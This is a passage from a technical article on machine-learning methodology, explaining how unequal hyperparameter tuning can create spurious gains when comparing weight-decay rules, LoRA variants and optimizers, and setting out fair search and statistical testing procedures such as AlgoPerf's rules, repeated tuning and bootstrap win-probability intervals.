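Apte trained language models with between 73 million and 932 million parameters under both rules, with the weight-decay rule as the only deliberate difference between the two sets of runs. All runs used λ = 0.1, a common value in published recipes, and both rules shared a learning rate that came from a scaling formula rather than from tuning each run. With scaled decay, the smallest model reached the standard version's best loss in 22% fewer steps, and the largest did so in 29% fewer.

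But sharing λ does not give the two rules the same amount of decay. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) calculates that with a typical schedule, the scaled rule applies only 73% as much decay over a full run. If the shared λ is too high for both methods, the scaled rule will perform better because its total decay is closer to a good amount, even if fading the decay has no benefit of its own.

Xin repeated the comparison on much smaller models and measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. Xin first gave standard and scaled decay the same learning rate and the same product of learning rate and λ, both predicted by a formula from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 model. With these settings, scaled decay improved the smallest model by 0.0350 bits per byte, while the seed noise was 0.0010.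 The improvement would have easily passed any significance test that accounted only for seed noise. Xin estimated that standard decay would have needed 1.52 times as much compute to match it.

Xin then ran a grid search of 39 runs over both the learning rate and the product. For each method, Xin fitted a quadratic surface to the scores to locate the optimum, and extended the grid when the optimum fell on its edge. Both methods did best with far less decay than the shared setting gave them. The best product was 26% of the starting value for scaled decay and 19% for standard decay, so the shared setting had suited standard decay less well.

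Xin then retrained each method at its own optimum with four paired seeds. The gap was now 0.0026 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), equivalent to a 1.03-fold compute saving. About 93% of the original difference had come from tuning differences. Scaled decay still won on all four seeds and the interval excludes zero, so the small advantage appears to be real at these settings. Its practical value is less certain, because the interval extends below 0.002, Xin's preregistered threshold for practical significance.

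This second interval also reflects only variation between seeds. When Xin made a modest change to the search, restricting the grid to the original learning rate and tuning the product alone, the gap was 0.0036, just outside the interval.

The larger models had only this simpler kind of tuning, so the table uses it for all three sizes. These models use different subsets of their parameters for different pieces of text, and the active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one piece.

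| Active parameters | Gap at the shared setting | Gap after tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubled because the tuned gap grew and the untuned gap shrank. The untuned gap shrank mostly because the starting formula happened to suit the larger models better, so the shrinkage is weak evidence about the merits of scaled decay. If the untuned gap had stayed at 0.0350, the share would have risen only to about 15%.

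The growth in the tuned gap is also uncertain. The two larger models had one seed per setting, and the increase of 0.0015 is only about twice the standard deviation of the gap across seeds. The fitted optimum lay outside the range Xin tried for scaled decay at the middle size and for both methods at the largest size, so a wider sweep could change those rows. Xin had planned a fourth model with 51 million active parameters but lacked the compute to run it.

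It is therefore still unclear how much of the 29% saving at 932 million parameters would remain after tuning. Xin's largest model has half as many active parameters as Apte's smallest and was trained on about a fifth as much text per active parameter. If the gap after tuning grows with model size, more of the gain may remain in large models, though Xin warns against extrapolating that far.

Carrying settings over from small models to large ones does not solve the problem either. When Xin predicted the best product for the largest model from the two smaller ones, the prediction was too high for both methods. Using it would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte with standard decay and 0.0020 with scaled decay. Each increase is more than a quarter of the 0.0051 gap that the comparison was meant to measure.

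### Variants of LoRA

Both of these disputes are about training a network from scratch. The same problem is widespread in research on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a language model with limited computing resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is small, so A and B have far fewer entries to train than W.

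Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA starts A at random and B at zero, while PiSSA starts both from the largest components of W. The PiSSA paper reported an accuracy gain of around 10% on a set of math problems. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and the DoRA paper reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such variants handled hyperparameters. Fifty-four came from major conferences and journals over three years, and the rest were influential or recent preprints. The results in 46 of the 64 papers came from a fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered all three hyperparameters in the audit: learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step) and rank.

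An audit like this avoids some of the selection problem with re-evaluations because it covers a field, not just the papers that someone doubted. But it counts papers where a tuning gap could arise, and some of those may still have correct conclusions, since a fixed learning rate can happen to suit both methods.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on math problems with ordinary LoRA and nine variants. They varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude and averaged three runs at each value. With each method at its own best learning rate, all ten were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. The best learning rate was ten times lower for PiSSA than for ordinary LoRA, and about 18 times lower for two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA.

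Their explanation is that the variants start training where the loss curves more sharply. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½κx², where x is the distance from the minimum and κ is the curvature. The gradient is κx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηκ)x. If η is larger than 2/κ, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began, so training diverges. Higher curvature therefore calls for a lower learning rate.

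Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training and found it about ten times as high for PiSSA as for ordinary LoRA, which matches the difference in learning rates. The relation isn't exact, since the curvature was up to 100 times as high for OLoRA and LoRA-GA. Still, it gives a reason to expect that using the same learning rate for every method will favor some of them.

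The results for a second model, Gemma-3-1B, show how misleading it can be to compare algorithms at a shared learning rate. The table gives accuracy on math problems, averaged over three runs with a batch size of 64. The last column is calculated from the published means and standard deviations using Welch's formula.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA − LoRA | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 | 18.5 |
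| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 | 6.6 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 | −2.0 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 | −7.6 |

These real results resemble the invented example with five learning rates. PiSSA is significantly better in the first two rows and LoRA is significantly better in the last. PiSSA's best result over the whole grid is 20.68 and LoRA's is 20.46, a difference of 0.22 points with a standard error of 0.64. Both best results were picked on test accuracy, so both are probably a little too high.

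With only three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for PiSSA's lead at the peaks extends from about −1.5 to 2.0 points, so either method could still be better by a point. The experiment does rule out, at least on this task, a lead close to the 4.55 points seen at the lowest learning rate in the table.

The pattern held on larger models, where Lee and colleagues tested four of the nine variants. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best and worst methods differed by 0.43 points in math and 1.75 in programming. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they differed by 1.81 points in math. On Gemma, the order of the methods also changed with the rank. In math, PiSSA trailed ordinary LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led by about 0.3 at the highest rank. Some of these small differences may be real, but they don't support a general claim that one variant is better.

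In their search, Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate schedule and warmup period fixed, but the Adam experiments show that the schedule alone can determine the result of a comparison. They mention but did not test LoRA-One, a variant whose developers reported that it outperformed ordinary LoRA by about 2% on a Llama model after full sweeps of the learning rate.

### Gains that survived tuning

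Some differences remain after careful tuning. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a fully tuned Adam trained one language model to a target error in only 60% of the steps that SGD with momentum needed. The differences between optimizers on the VGG network had disappeared under the same tuning protocol, so the protocol could lead to either result.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested on a larger scale whether gains survive tuning. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues first showed that the usual baseline was weak, because tuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters made training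 up to twice as fast.

They then tuned AdamW and ten competitors by coordinate descent, which means varying one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, keeping the best value, and cycling through the list until no change helps. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. The best values differed quite a bit between optimizers. Lion, for instance, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

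After tuning, no competitor was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, Soap and Kron, which all use the matrix structure of the weights, were still about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to roughly half a billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Their advantage therefore shrank with model size, whereas the advantage Xin measured seemed to grow, and a new optimizer may not follow either trend.

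The figure of 1.1 is less certain than a seed-only interval would suggest, for two reasons. First, at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the hyperparameters from smaller models rather than searching again, and Xin's experiment shows that this can introduce errors comparable to a small gap. Second, the advantage depends on the batch size. Another benchmark from the same year, by Semenov and colleagues, found two other optimizers ahead of Muon. Both groups tuned carefully, but each held the batch size fixed, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that difference. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the Semenov study used batches of at most 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while those in the Wen study used at least 400,000.

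A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a saving of about 10% for Muon with weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. It used the earlier study's baseline setup, so it is not an independent check of the tuning. It also tested a new variant, MuonH, which controls the size of the weight matrices directly instead of through weight decay. MuonH saved 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. MuonH also beat AdamW on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the hyperparameters for both of those runs by hand, so unequal tuning could still explain part of that result.

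## Stating the claim and setting up the search for both algorithms

"A is better than B" can mean at least four things, and which algorithm ranks higher can depend on the meaning chosen. Experimenters have to choose a meaning before the first training run because it determines what to search over, how long to search and what the final test should compare.

### Four meanings of "better"

The table shows how four claims apply to the invented example with five learning rates. A scored 70, 80, 84, 80 and 60, and B scored 79, 81, 82, 81 and 79. Each score is a long-run average over seeds.

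| Claim | Quantity to compare | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Better at its best setting | Highest score at any setting in the search space | A, 84 to 82 |
| Better after a given tuning budget | Expected score of the best setting found in k random trials | B for k = 1 or 2, A for k = 3 or more |
| Better at one setting used across many tasks | Highest average over tasks that any single setting reaches | Open, because there is only one task |
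| Better over most reasonable settings | Scores at settings drawn at random | B, at four of the five rates |

The first claim matters to a company that can pay for a long search before training one important model. The second matters to a student who can do only ten runs, and the third to a library developer choosing default values. The fourth matters to people who have no good way to check whether their setting suits their problem.

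When two algorithms have different hyperparameters, as they often do, their settings don't pair up as the five learning rates do. For the fourth claim, an experimenter can instead compare a random setting of A with an independently drawn setting of B. In the example, A wins 9 of the 25 pairings and B wins 16.

The same disagreement occurs with real algorithms. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 hyperparameter settings of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target score on tasks such as translation and speech recognition. The optimizers were Muon; NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum; AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradients; and DiLoCo, which runs AdamW in an inner loop and periodically takes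 a larger step in an outer loop. A run's speed score is the task's time budget divided by the time the run needed to reach the target, or zero if it would have needed more than twice the budget. The table gives averages over the nine tasks.

| Optimizer | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Median setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
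| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Muon is best when each task gets its own setting, NAdamW is slightly ahead when all nine tasks share one setting, and DiLoCo has by far the best median. DiLoCo also had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five settings, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it at larger budgets. The scores in the first two columns are probably a little too high, as the best scores from a search tend to be. For runs that stopped short of the target, the time to reach it is an extrapolation.

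### Testing at published defaults

A different view is that hyperparameters are part of the algorithm, so there is nothing to tune. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) define an agent as an algorithm together with a hyperparameter setting in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Choi and colleagues likewise suggested counting Adam with a tuned epsilon as a separate optimizer. If AdamW at its published defaults is a complete procedure, comparing it with another complete procedure is legitimate, and a seed-only test is the right test.

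The AlgoPerf leaderboard gives some support to the view that an algorithm's name doesn't identify what was tested unless its settings are also given. The second-place entry was called AdEMAMix, but its settings phased in the slow running average over 500,000 steps, while training on the benchmark's tasks takes roughly 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average therefore contributed little, and Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as effectively a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the slow average, came 12th out of 13. Two Muon entries came 6th and 10th, with scores of 0.42 and 0.28. Giving the better one the other's hyperparameters lowered its score to 0.31, which accounts for most of the difference.

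A significant result at published defaults can guide people who will use those defaults on a similar task, but it doesn't show which algorithm would do better after tuning. Omi and colleagues compared algorithms that learn from recorded data, first at the settings their developers recommended or had published for the most similar data, and then after tuning. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL at the initial settings, but IQL did better once both were tuned.

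Developers can also choose defaults in different ways. An older algorithm's defaults may come from tasks that nobody uses any more, while the developers of a new one may have picked its defaults by looking at results on the tasks in their paper. Running both at their defaults then compares an algorithm tuned for those tasks with one that wasn't.

### One setting for many tasks

A fairer way to compare defaults is to choose them for both algorithms by the same procedure. Patterson and colleagues designed their benchmark for this purpose. It has four steps:

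1. Run every setting of every algorithm on every task a few times (three in their main example).
2. Convert the scores to a common scale, so that they can be averaged over tasks.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average.
4. Run the chosen setting many more times on each task, perhaps 100, and report those results.

For the second step, they pool the scores on a task from all runs of all algorithms at all settings. A score x then becomes

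CDF(x) = (number of scores in the pool below x) / (number of scores in the pool).

A value of 0.25 means that a run beat a quarter of the pool. This makes scores comparable across easy and hard tasks, but each score depends on what else is in the pool. Adding many poor settings raises the scores of the decent ones and shrinks the differences between them. Experimenters therefore need to fix the pool before they look at the ranking.

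Choosing one setting for all tasks also takes less compute than choosing one for each. The average over tasks is less noisy than the score on any one of them, so each setting needs fewer runs, and the saved compute can be used for the last step. On the six small reinforcement learning tasks, the four algorithms ranked the same as with separate tuning. But one of them, a neural network agent that had looked reliable when tuned for each task, did worse than random behavior on CliffWorld and LunarLander at its single setting.

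Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each task. They rescale scores so that the 5th percentile of observed performance on a task becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1, and define

sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single setting).

Suppose one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95, the better single setting averages 0.65, and the sensitivity is the difference, 0.30. Noise inflates this number because picking the best setting separately for each task gives more chances to pick one that scored well by luck. Adkins and colleagues used 200 runs per setting to limit this inflation.

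An algorithm that fails at every setting has zero sensitivity, so low sensitivity is not a merit by itself. They therefore plot sensitivity against the score after tuning for each task. Subtracting sensitivity from that score gives the score at the best single setting across all tasks. If a modification raises the tuned score by 0.05 and the sensitivity by 0.08, the algorithm gets better for people who tune it for each task but 0.03 worse for people who want one default.

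They applied the method to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in over 4.3 million runs on simulated robots. Several common additions to PPO normalize quantities such as its inputs, partly to make tuning easier. The additions that improved PPO's tuned performance also made it more sensitive to its hyperparameters, and the others changed little. Some of the reported improvements may therefore come from heavier reliance on tuning.

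### Do learning-rate-free methods remove the problem?

If an algorithm could set its own learning rate, much of this difficulty might disappear. Several methods try to do this using a result about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. If no gradient is larger than G, the best constant learning rate for K training steps is

η = D / (G√K),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Nobody knows D in advance, so the methods estimate it during training. One called DoG uses the largest distance the weights have moved so far.

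In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on eight AlgoPerf tasks. With their published defaults and no added learning rate schedule, only one of the methods reached any target, and it did so on a single task. AdamW and NAdamW did much better, also with one setting for all tasks, but that setting came from a search over these same tasks.

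To make the comparison fair, the team tuned the two most promising methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, with the same kind of search. For each of three training horizons (the point at which the learning rate schedule reaches zero), they tried 200 settings, retrained the best three with five seeds and kept the one with the highest benchmark score. The final scores were 0.498 for AdamW, 0.480 for NAdamW, 0.477 for Prodigy and 0.469 for Mechanic. Removing the learning rate gave no detectable advantage, even though the same number of trials had to cover one more hyperparameter for AdamW and NAdamW.

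These differences are too small to rank the four. AdamW's own score fell from 0.498 to 0.242 when its horizon changed from a third to half of the maximum steps. The team also chose and scored the settings on the same eight tasks, so the results don't show how well they would work on new tasks.

The two rounds of testing show that the choice of baseline can decide the result. A new method that needs no tuning looks better than it should next to AdamW at library defaults, and worse than it should next to AdamW tuned for each task. A claim about one setting across many tasks should be tested against AdamW at a single, well-chosen setting.

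### What to tune, and over what ranges

Once the claim is fixed, the search can begin with a list of every hyperparameter of both algorithms, including those people usually leave at their defaults. The list may be long. Adkins and colleagues count 16 for DQN, an influential reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, and 25 for its successor Rainbow, not counting the design of the network. Even the "learning-rate-free" methods have settings for momentum, weight decay, the training horizon and the initial guess at D. For each hyperparameter, the experimenter should record either a range to search or a fixed value and the reason for choosing it. Tuning Adam's epsilon changed a published conclusion after years in which people had used the default without examining it, and the 2026 AlgoPerf sweeps still fixed it at 10⁻⁸.

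Few experimenters can tune every hyperparameter. In those sweeps, the learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters, and momentum often mattered as well. Omi and colleagues found that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, though which ones can vary by dataset. For ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate matters most overall, but sequence length matters more on some tasks. A pilot study on one task can therefore miss a hyperparameter that is decisive on another.

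Each range also needs a scale. A learning rate multiplies the gradient, so experimenters usually sample it on a logarithmic scale, which gives the interval from 0.001 to 0.01 as many trials as the one from 0.01 to 0.1. Momentum with coefficient β averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Sampling β evenly between 0.9 and 0.999 would put 91% of the trials below 0.99, whereas sampling 1 − β on a logarithmic scale would put half of them there.

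Searching the same numerical range for both algorithms is often unfair. The best learning rates for ordinary LoRA and PiSSA, for instance, were far apart, so a range built around one method could miss the best values for the other.

Separate search ranges create another problem, because a narrow range around a value known to work benefits from earlier tuning that the comparison doesn't count. In the AlgoPerf sweeps, only 1% of DiLoCo's settings had a speed score of 0.2 or less, compared with 70% for NAdamW and 85% for AdEMAMix. Kasimbeg and colleagues call DiLoCo the most robust of the four algorithms. But the highest learning rate in DiLoCo's range was only about 3 times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 10,000 times for AdEMAMix. DiLoCo's good median score may owe as much to its narrow ranges as to the algorithm.

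Using the same procedure to choose each algorithm's search ranges is fairer than using the same ranges for both. An experimenter can give each algorithm the same number of exploratory runs, center each range on the region that looks promising, and make the ranges equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The exploratory runs then count toward the tuning budget.

### Hyperparameters that depend on each other

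Some hyperparameters need to be tuned together because the best value of one depends on the value of another. For example, a learning rate schedule has a shape and a peak value, called the base learning rate. A constant schedule stays at its peak for the whole run, while a cosine schedule falls to zero and averages half its peak. Comparing the two at the same base learning rate therefore tests a difference in average learning rate as well as a difference in shape.

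Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, tried every schedule shape at 16 base learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and judged each shape at its best rate. The base learning rate mattered far more than the family of shapes, except that constant schedules were always worse. Without this sweep, differences in base learning rate would have hidden the differences between shapes. Weight decay also strongly affected which shape was best, so the best shape at one weight decay may not be the best at another.

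Sweeping one hyperparameter for every value of another takes many training runs. The image experiments took more than ten million, which was possible only because the models were tiny. Drawing both hyperparameters at random in every trial takes fewer runs. An experimenter who knows how the two are coupled can also reduce the number of runs by searching over a combination of them, as Choi and colleagues did with Adam's learning rate divided by epsilon.

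### When the best value lies at the edge

If the best value found is the largest or smallest one tried, a better one may lie outside the range. The experimenter should then extend the range and search again, applying the same rule to both algorithms.

With many hyperparameters, this is harder to judge by eye. Suppose a search draws d hyperparameters evenly from their ranges, and "near an edge" means within 5% of either end. The chance that a random setting has at least one value near an edge is 1 − 0.9^d, which is 65% for ten hyperparameters. So a winning setting with a value near an edge means little.

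Omi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the best tenth of each algorithm's settings with all of its settings. For BCQ, 85.4% of the best settings had a hyperparameter value near an edge of its range, compared with 85.2% of all settings, so the best settings were about as likely as the rest to be near an edge. The largest excess was 4.8 percentage points, for CQL. This check pools all hyperparameters, so it could miss one whose best values cluster near one end of its range. Plotting the scores against each hyperparameter separately would reveal such a cluster.

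### Equal budgets

Search budgets can be equal in the number of settings tried or in compute, and the two differ when one algorithm is slower. On AlgoPerf's ad-click prediction task, one Muon entry took 1.96 times as long per step as the NAdamW baseline, so with the same compute and the same number of steps per trial, it would get about half as many trials. Their step times were much closer on most of the other tasks. Compute is usually the better measure for practical advice, as long as both implementations are reasonably efficient.

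An algorithm with more hyperparameters generally needs more trials. Suppose that half of each hyperparameter's range is good, and that a setting works only if every value is in its good half. With three hyperparameters, one random setting in eight works, and 23 trials give a 95% chance of finding one. With six, one in 64 works, and the same chance takes 191 trials. Random search needs almost no extra trials for hyperparameters that hardly affect the score, so the number of trials depends on how many hyperparameters do affect it.

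Whether the more complicated algorithm should get those extra trials depends on the claim. If the claim is that one algorithm is better after 20 trials, both get 20, and the comparison should count difficulty of tuning as a disadvantage. If the claim is that one is better at its best setting, both searches should continue until more trials stop helping, even if one takes much longer. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise for the algorithms they studied. But in their tasks with continuous movement, the ranking of algorithms was still changing after the scores had mostly leveled off.

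### Fixing the selection rule in advance

The last step before the search is to decide which data, which measure, and how many runs will determine the winning setting. An experimenter who leaves this undecided can later choose the measure that favors the preferred algorithm. When scores are noisy, a sensible rule is the one used in the learning-rate-free study, which screened many settings with little compute and then retrained the best few with new seeds.

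In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of them preferred. Its two main hyperparameters are the learning rate and β, which controls the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the original model. They trained five sizes of the model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of values for both hyperparameters and scored the resulting models on eleven benchmarks.

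To measure how good a selected setting was, they used

regret = (best score − selected score) / (best score − worst score),

which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 over all the benchmarks. If scores were spread evenly between worst and best, picking at random would give about 0.5. Part of the reason may be that β appears in the formula for the loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. But even at a fixed β, lower loss went with better benchmark scores at some model sizes and with worse scores at others.

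The best learning rate also depends on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.0000004 when judged by chat quality and 0.000002, five times higher, when judged by tests of abilities such as math and reasoning. Researchers who name their selection measure only after the results of a DPO comparison are in could have used either measure.

Borrowing a setting from another dataset is also risky. Mahadik and colleagues repeated part of the grid with a second set of preference data and measured the regret of reusing the best setting from the first, where 0 meant it was still the best of the nine shared settings and 1 meant it was the worst. The regret was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 and 0.67 for the next two, and 1 for the two largest. Settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes either. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's best setting gave the worst available result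 on the 4-billion-parameter model.

They trained only one run per setting, so seed noise may have caused some of these reversals, and a regret of 1 can be a small loss when all nine settings score alike. Two datasets are also too few to show how common such reversals are. Still, a baseline that uses a setting from an older paper with different data may be badly tuned, even if the setting was chosen carefully for that paper. Mahadik and colleagues suggest starting from the old setting and running a small new search. Short runs can limit the compute this takes, since the ranking of settings after about 30% of training already resembled the final one, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.90.

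### AlgoPerf's rules as a worked example

AlgoPerf has rules for most of these decisions. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the organizers describe the two sets of rules they used for the first competition.

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What the entrant submits | An algorithm and one search space for all tasks | An algorithm that needs no outside tuning |
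| Settings tried per task | 5, sampled from the search space | 1, or any number within the run's own time |
| Result of one round | Time of the fastest setting to reach the target | Time to reach the target, including any tuning |
| Score on a task | Median of 5 rounds with different seeds | Median of 5 rounds with different seeds |

In MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, external tuning tests the claim "better after a budget of five settings", and self-tuning is close to testing "better at one setting across many tasks". Entrants choose their own search ranges, so no algorithm has to use a range designed for another. All algorithms are measured by time on fixed hardware, so slow ones are penalized. According to the benchmark's results page, the organizers ran all the scoring, so entrants couldn't pick their best runs.

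The rules limit tuning during scoring but not beforehand. Entrants knew the main tasks and could use as much compute as they liked to choose a good search space or default. As a partial safeguard, the first competition also used hidden variants of the tasks, for example with a different activation function, and an entry that failed on a variant lost its score for the original task. Such careful scoring takes a lot of compute, about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight GPUs for one external-tuning entry.

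The two sets of rules gave different winners. Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon uses the matrix structure of the weights, won under external tuning and trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no decaying learning rate schedule, won under self-tuning and was about 8% faster than its baseline. That entry would have come eighth under the external-tuning rules.

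The 2026 results cover only self-tuning, with 13 entries and nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although its best entry reached the target on only six tasks. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking with every target 10% easier, Schedule-Free AdamW still came first, but with a different entry. The AdEMAMix entry that used its slow average rose from 12th to 2nd, while the AdEMAMix entry that amounted to AdamW fell from 2nd to 7th. Whether AdEMAMix beats AdamW in this benchmark therefore depends on the target, which the organizers had set before scoring the entries.

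## Repeating the whole tuning process inside the test

Even a fair search gives each algorithm only one setting, and how good that setting is depends partly on luck. Bouthillier and colleagues propose treating the search like any other random part of training. The experimenter runs it again for every repetition, so the spread among the scores includes the variation caused by the search. They also describe a procedure for people who have the compute for only one search.

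### Two ways to repeat a comparison

The full procedure, which they call the ideal estimator, works as follows for each algorithm:

1. Draw new seeds, and divide the data at random into a development part and a test part.
2. Search over T settings, using only the development part for training and validation.
3. Train a model at the winning setting on all the development data, and score it on the test part.
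4. Do all of this k times and average the k scores.

In the procedure that uses less compute, the experimenter searches for hyperparameters only once. For each of the k repetitions, they draw new seeds and a new data split, train one model with the chosen setting, and score it.

Repeating the full tuning process k times, with T settings tried each time, takes about k × T training runs, while tuning once and reusing the chosen settings takes about k + T. With k = 30 and T = 50, that is 1,500 runs (1,530 with the final model of each repetition) against 80, and comparing two algorithms doubles both numbers. Trying 50 settings is realistic, since in most of the searches by Bouthillier and colleagues, the spread between repeated searches had stopped shrinking by then. At k = 100, they measured 1,070 hours for the full procedure and 21 hours for tuning once.

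Repeating the search for every run takes more compute, but it makes the average much more precise. In the model from the section on seeds, u is the standard deviation between searches and s is the standard deviation between runs at one setting. The average of k runs has variance u² + s²/k with a single search and (u² + s²)/k with a new search for each run. With k = 30 and u = s, the standard errors are 1.02s and 0.26s.

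Researchers who run the hyperparameter search only once should at least randomize everything else, including the data split, the data order and the initial weights. This needs no extra training runs and, as the section on seeds showed, makes the average more precise on most tasks. But it matched the full procedure, which repeats the search, only on the protein-fragment task. Bouthillier and colleagues suspect this was because tuning added little variance there.

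If the split is redrawn after the search, the new test sets will include some examples that were used to choose the setting. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* treats tuning as part of the procedure being evaluated, but only if the search uses nothing outside the training portion of each split. The full procedure meets this condition, but redrawing the split after the search does not. The resulting optimism is probably minor, because networks gained little in the experiments on tuning with test data, and it should affect both algorithms about equally.

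Neither procedure removes the uncertainty from having a single dataset. Different splits reuse the same examples, so their scores are correlated, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* shows that part of the variance remains however many splits the experimenter draws. Strictly, the test result concerns performance over random splits of that dataset.

### Pairing the runs

Both procedures become more sensitive if the i-th run of A and the i-th run of B share a data split and, where it makes sense, their seeds. An unusually hard test set then lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference, because

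Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

However, pairing does not cancel luck in the hyperparameter search, and at fixed settings it can make a false positive more likely. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) presents a protocol for detecting small improvements. The experimenter trains both models from the same seed, records the difference, and repeats this for several seeds. If both settings stay fixed, every difference contains the same tuning gap, and pairing reduces the noise around that gap without reducing the gap. Suppose u = s, there are five seeds, and pairing halves the variance of the seed noise in the difference. The false-positive rate then rises from 42% to 55%, as it would if the number of seeds were doubled.

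### From paired scores to a conclusion

Bouthillier and colleagues estimate the probability that A beats B in a paired run, rather than comparing averages. The estimate is the share of pairs that A wins. Fregonara and colleagues use the same measure and count a tie as half a win.

A bootstrap gives the confidence interval. The experimenter draws N pairs at random, with replacement, from the N observed pairs and computes A's share of wins among them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these shares form the interval. Bouthillier and colleagues then apply three rules:

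- If the lower end is 0.5 or less, the result is not significant, and the experimenter should draw no conclusion.
- If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the advantage is too small to be meaningful, even if it is significant.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, A is better under the conditions of the experiment.

They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from improvements of the size papers typically report. If the paired differences follow a normal distribution, a probability of 0.75 means that A's average lead is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those differences.

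Suppose an experimenter runs the full procedure 30 times for each algorithm, and A wins 21 of the 30 pairs. The estimate is 0.70 and the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.87, so A passes, but it would fail with 20 wins. The table also shows a larger hypothetical experiment with a smaller advantage.

| Pairs | Wins for A | Estimated probability | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.83 | Not significant |
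| 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 | A is better |
| 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 | Significant but not meaningful |

In the second row, A counts as meaningfully better although its estimated probability is below 0.75, because the rule requires only that the interval include values above 0.75. With fewer than about 60 pairs, the interval is so wide that any significant result meets this condition. The threshold therefore has no effect at 30 pairs, and an experimenter who cares about the size of the advantage has to look at the interval itself.

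The usual recommendation of about 30 pairs comes from a sample-size formula for the Mann–Whitney test:

N ≥ ( (z₁ + z₂) / (√6 · (γ − 0.5)) )².

Here γ is the probability that the test should detect, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 for error rates of 5%. Detecting γ = 0.75 requires 29 repetitions. Smaller advantages require more, with 181 for γ = 0.6 and 722 for γ = 0.55.

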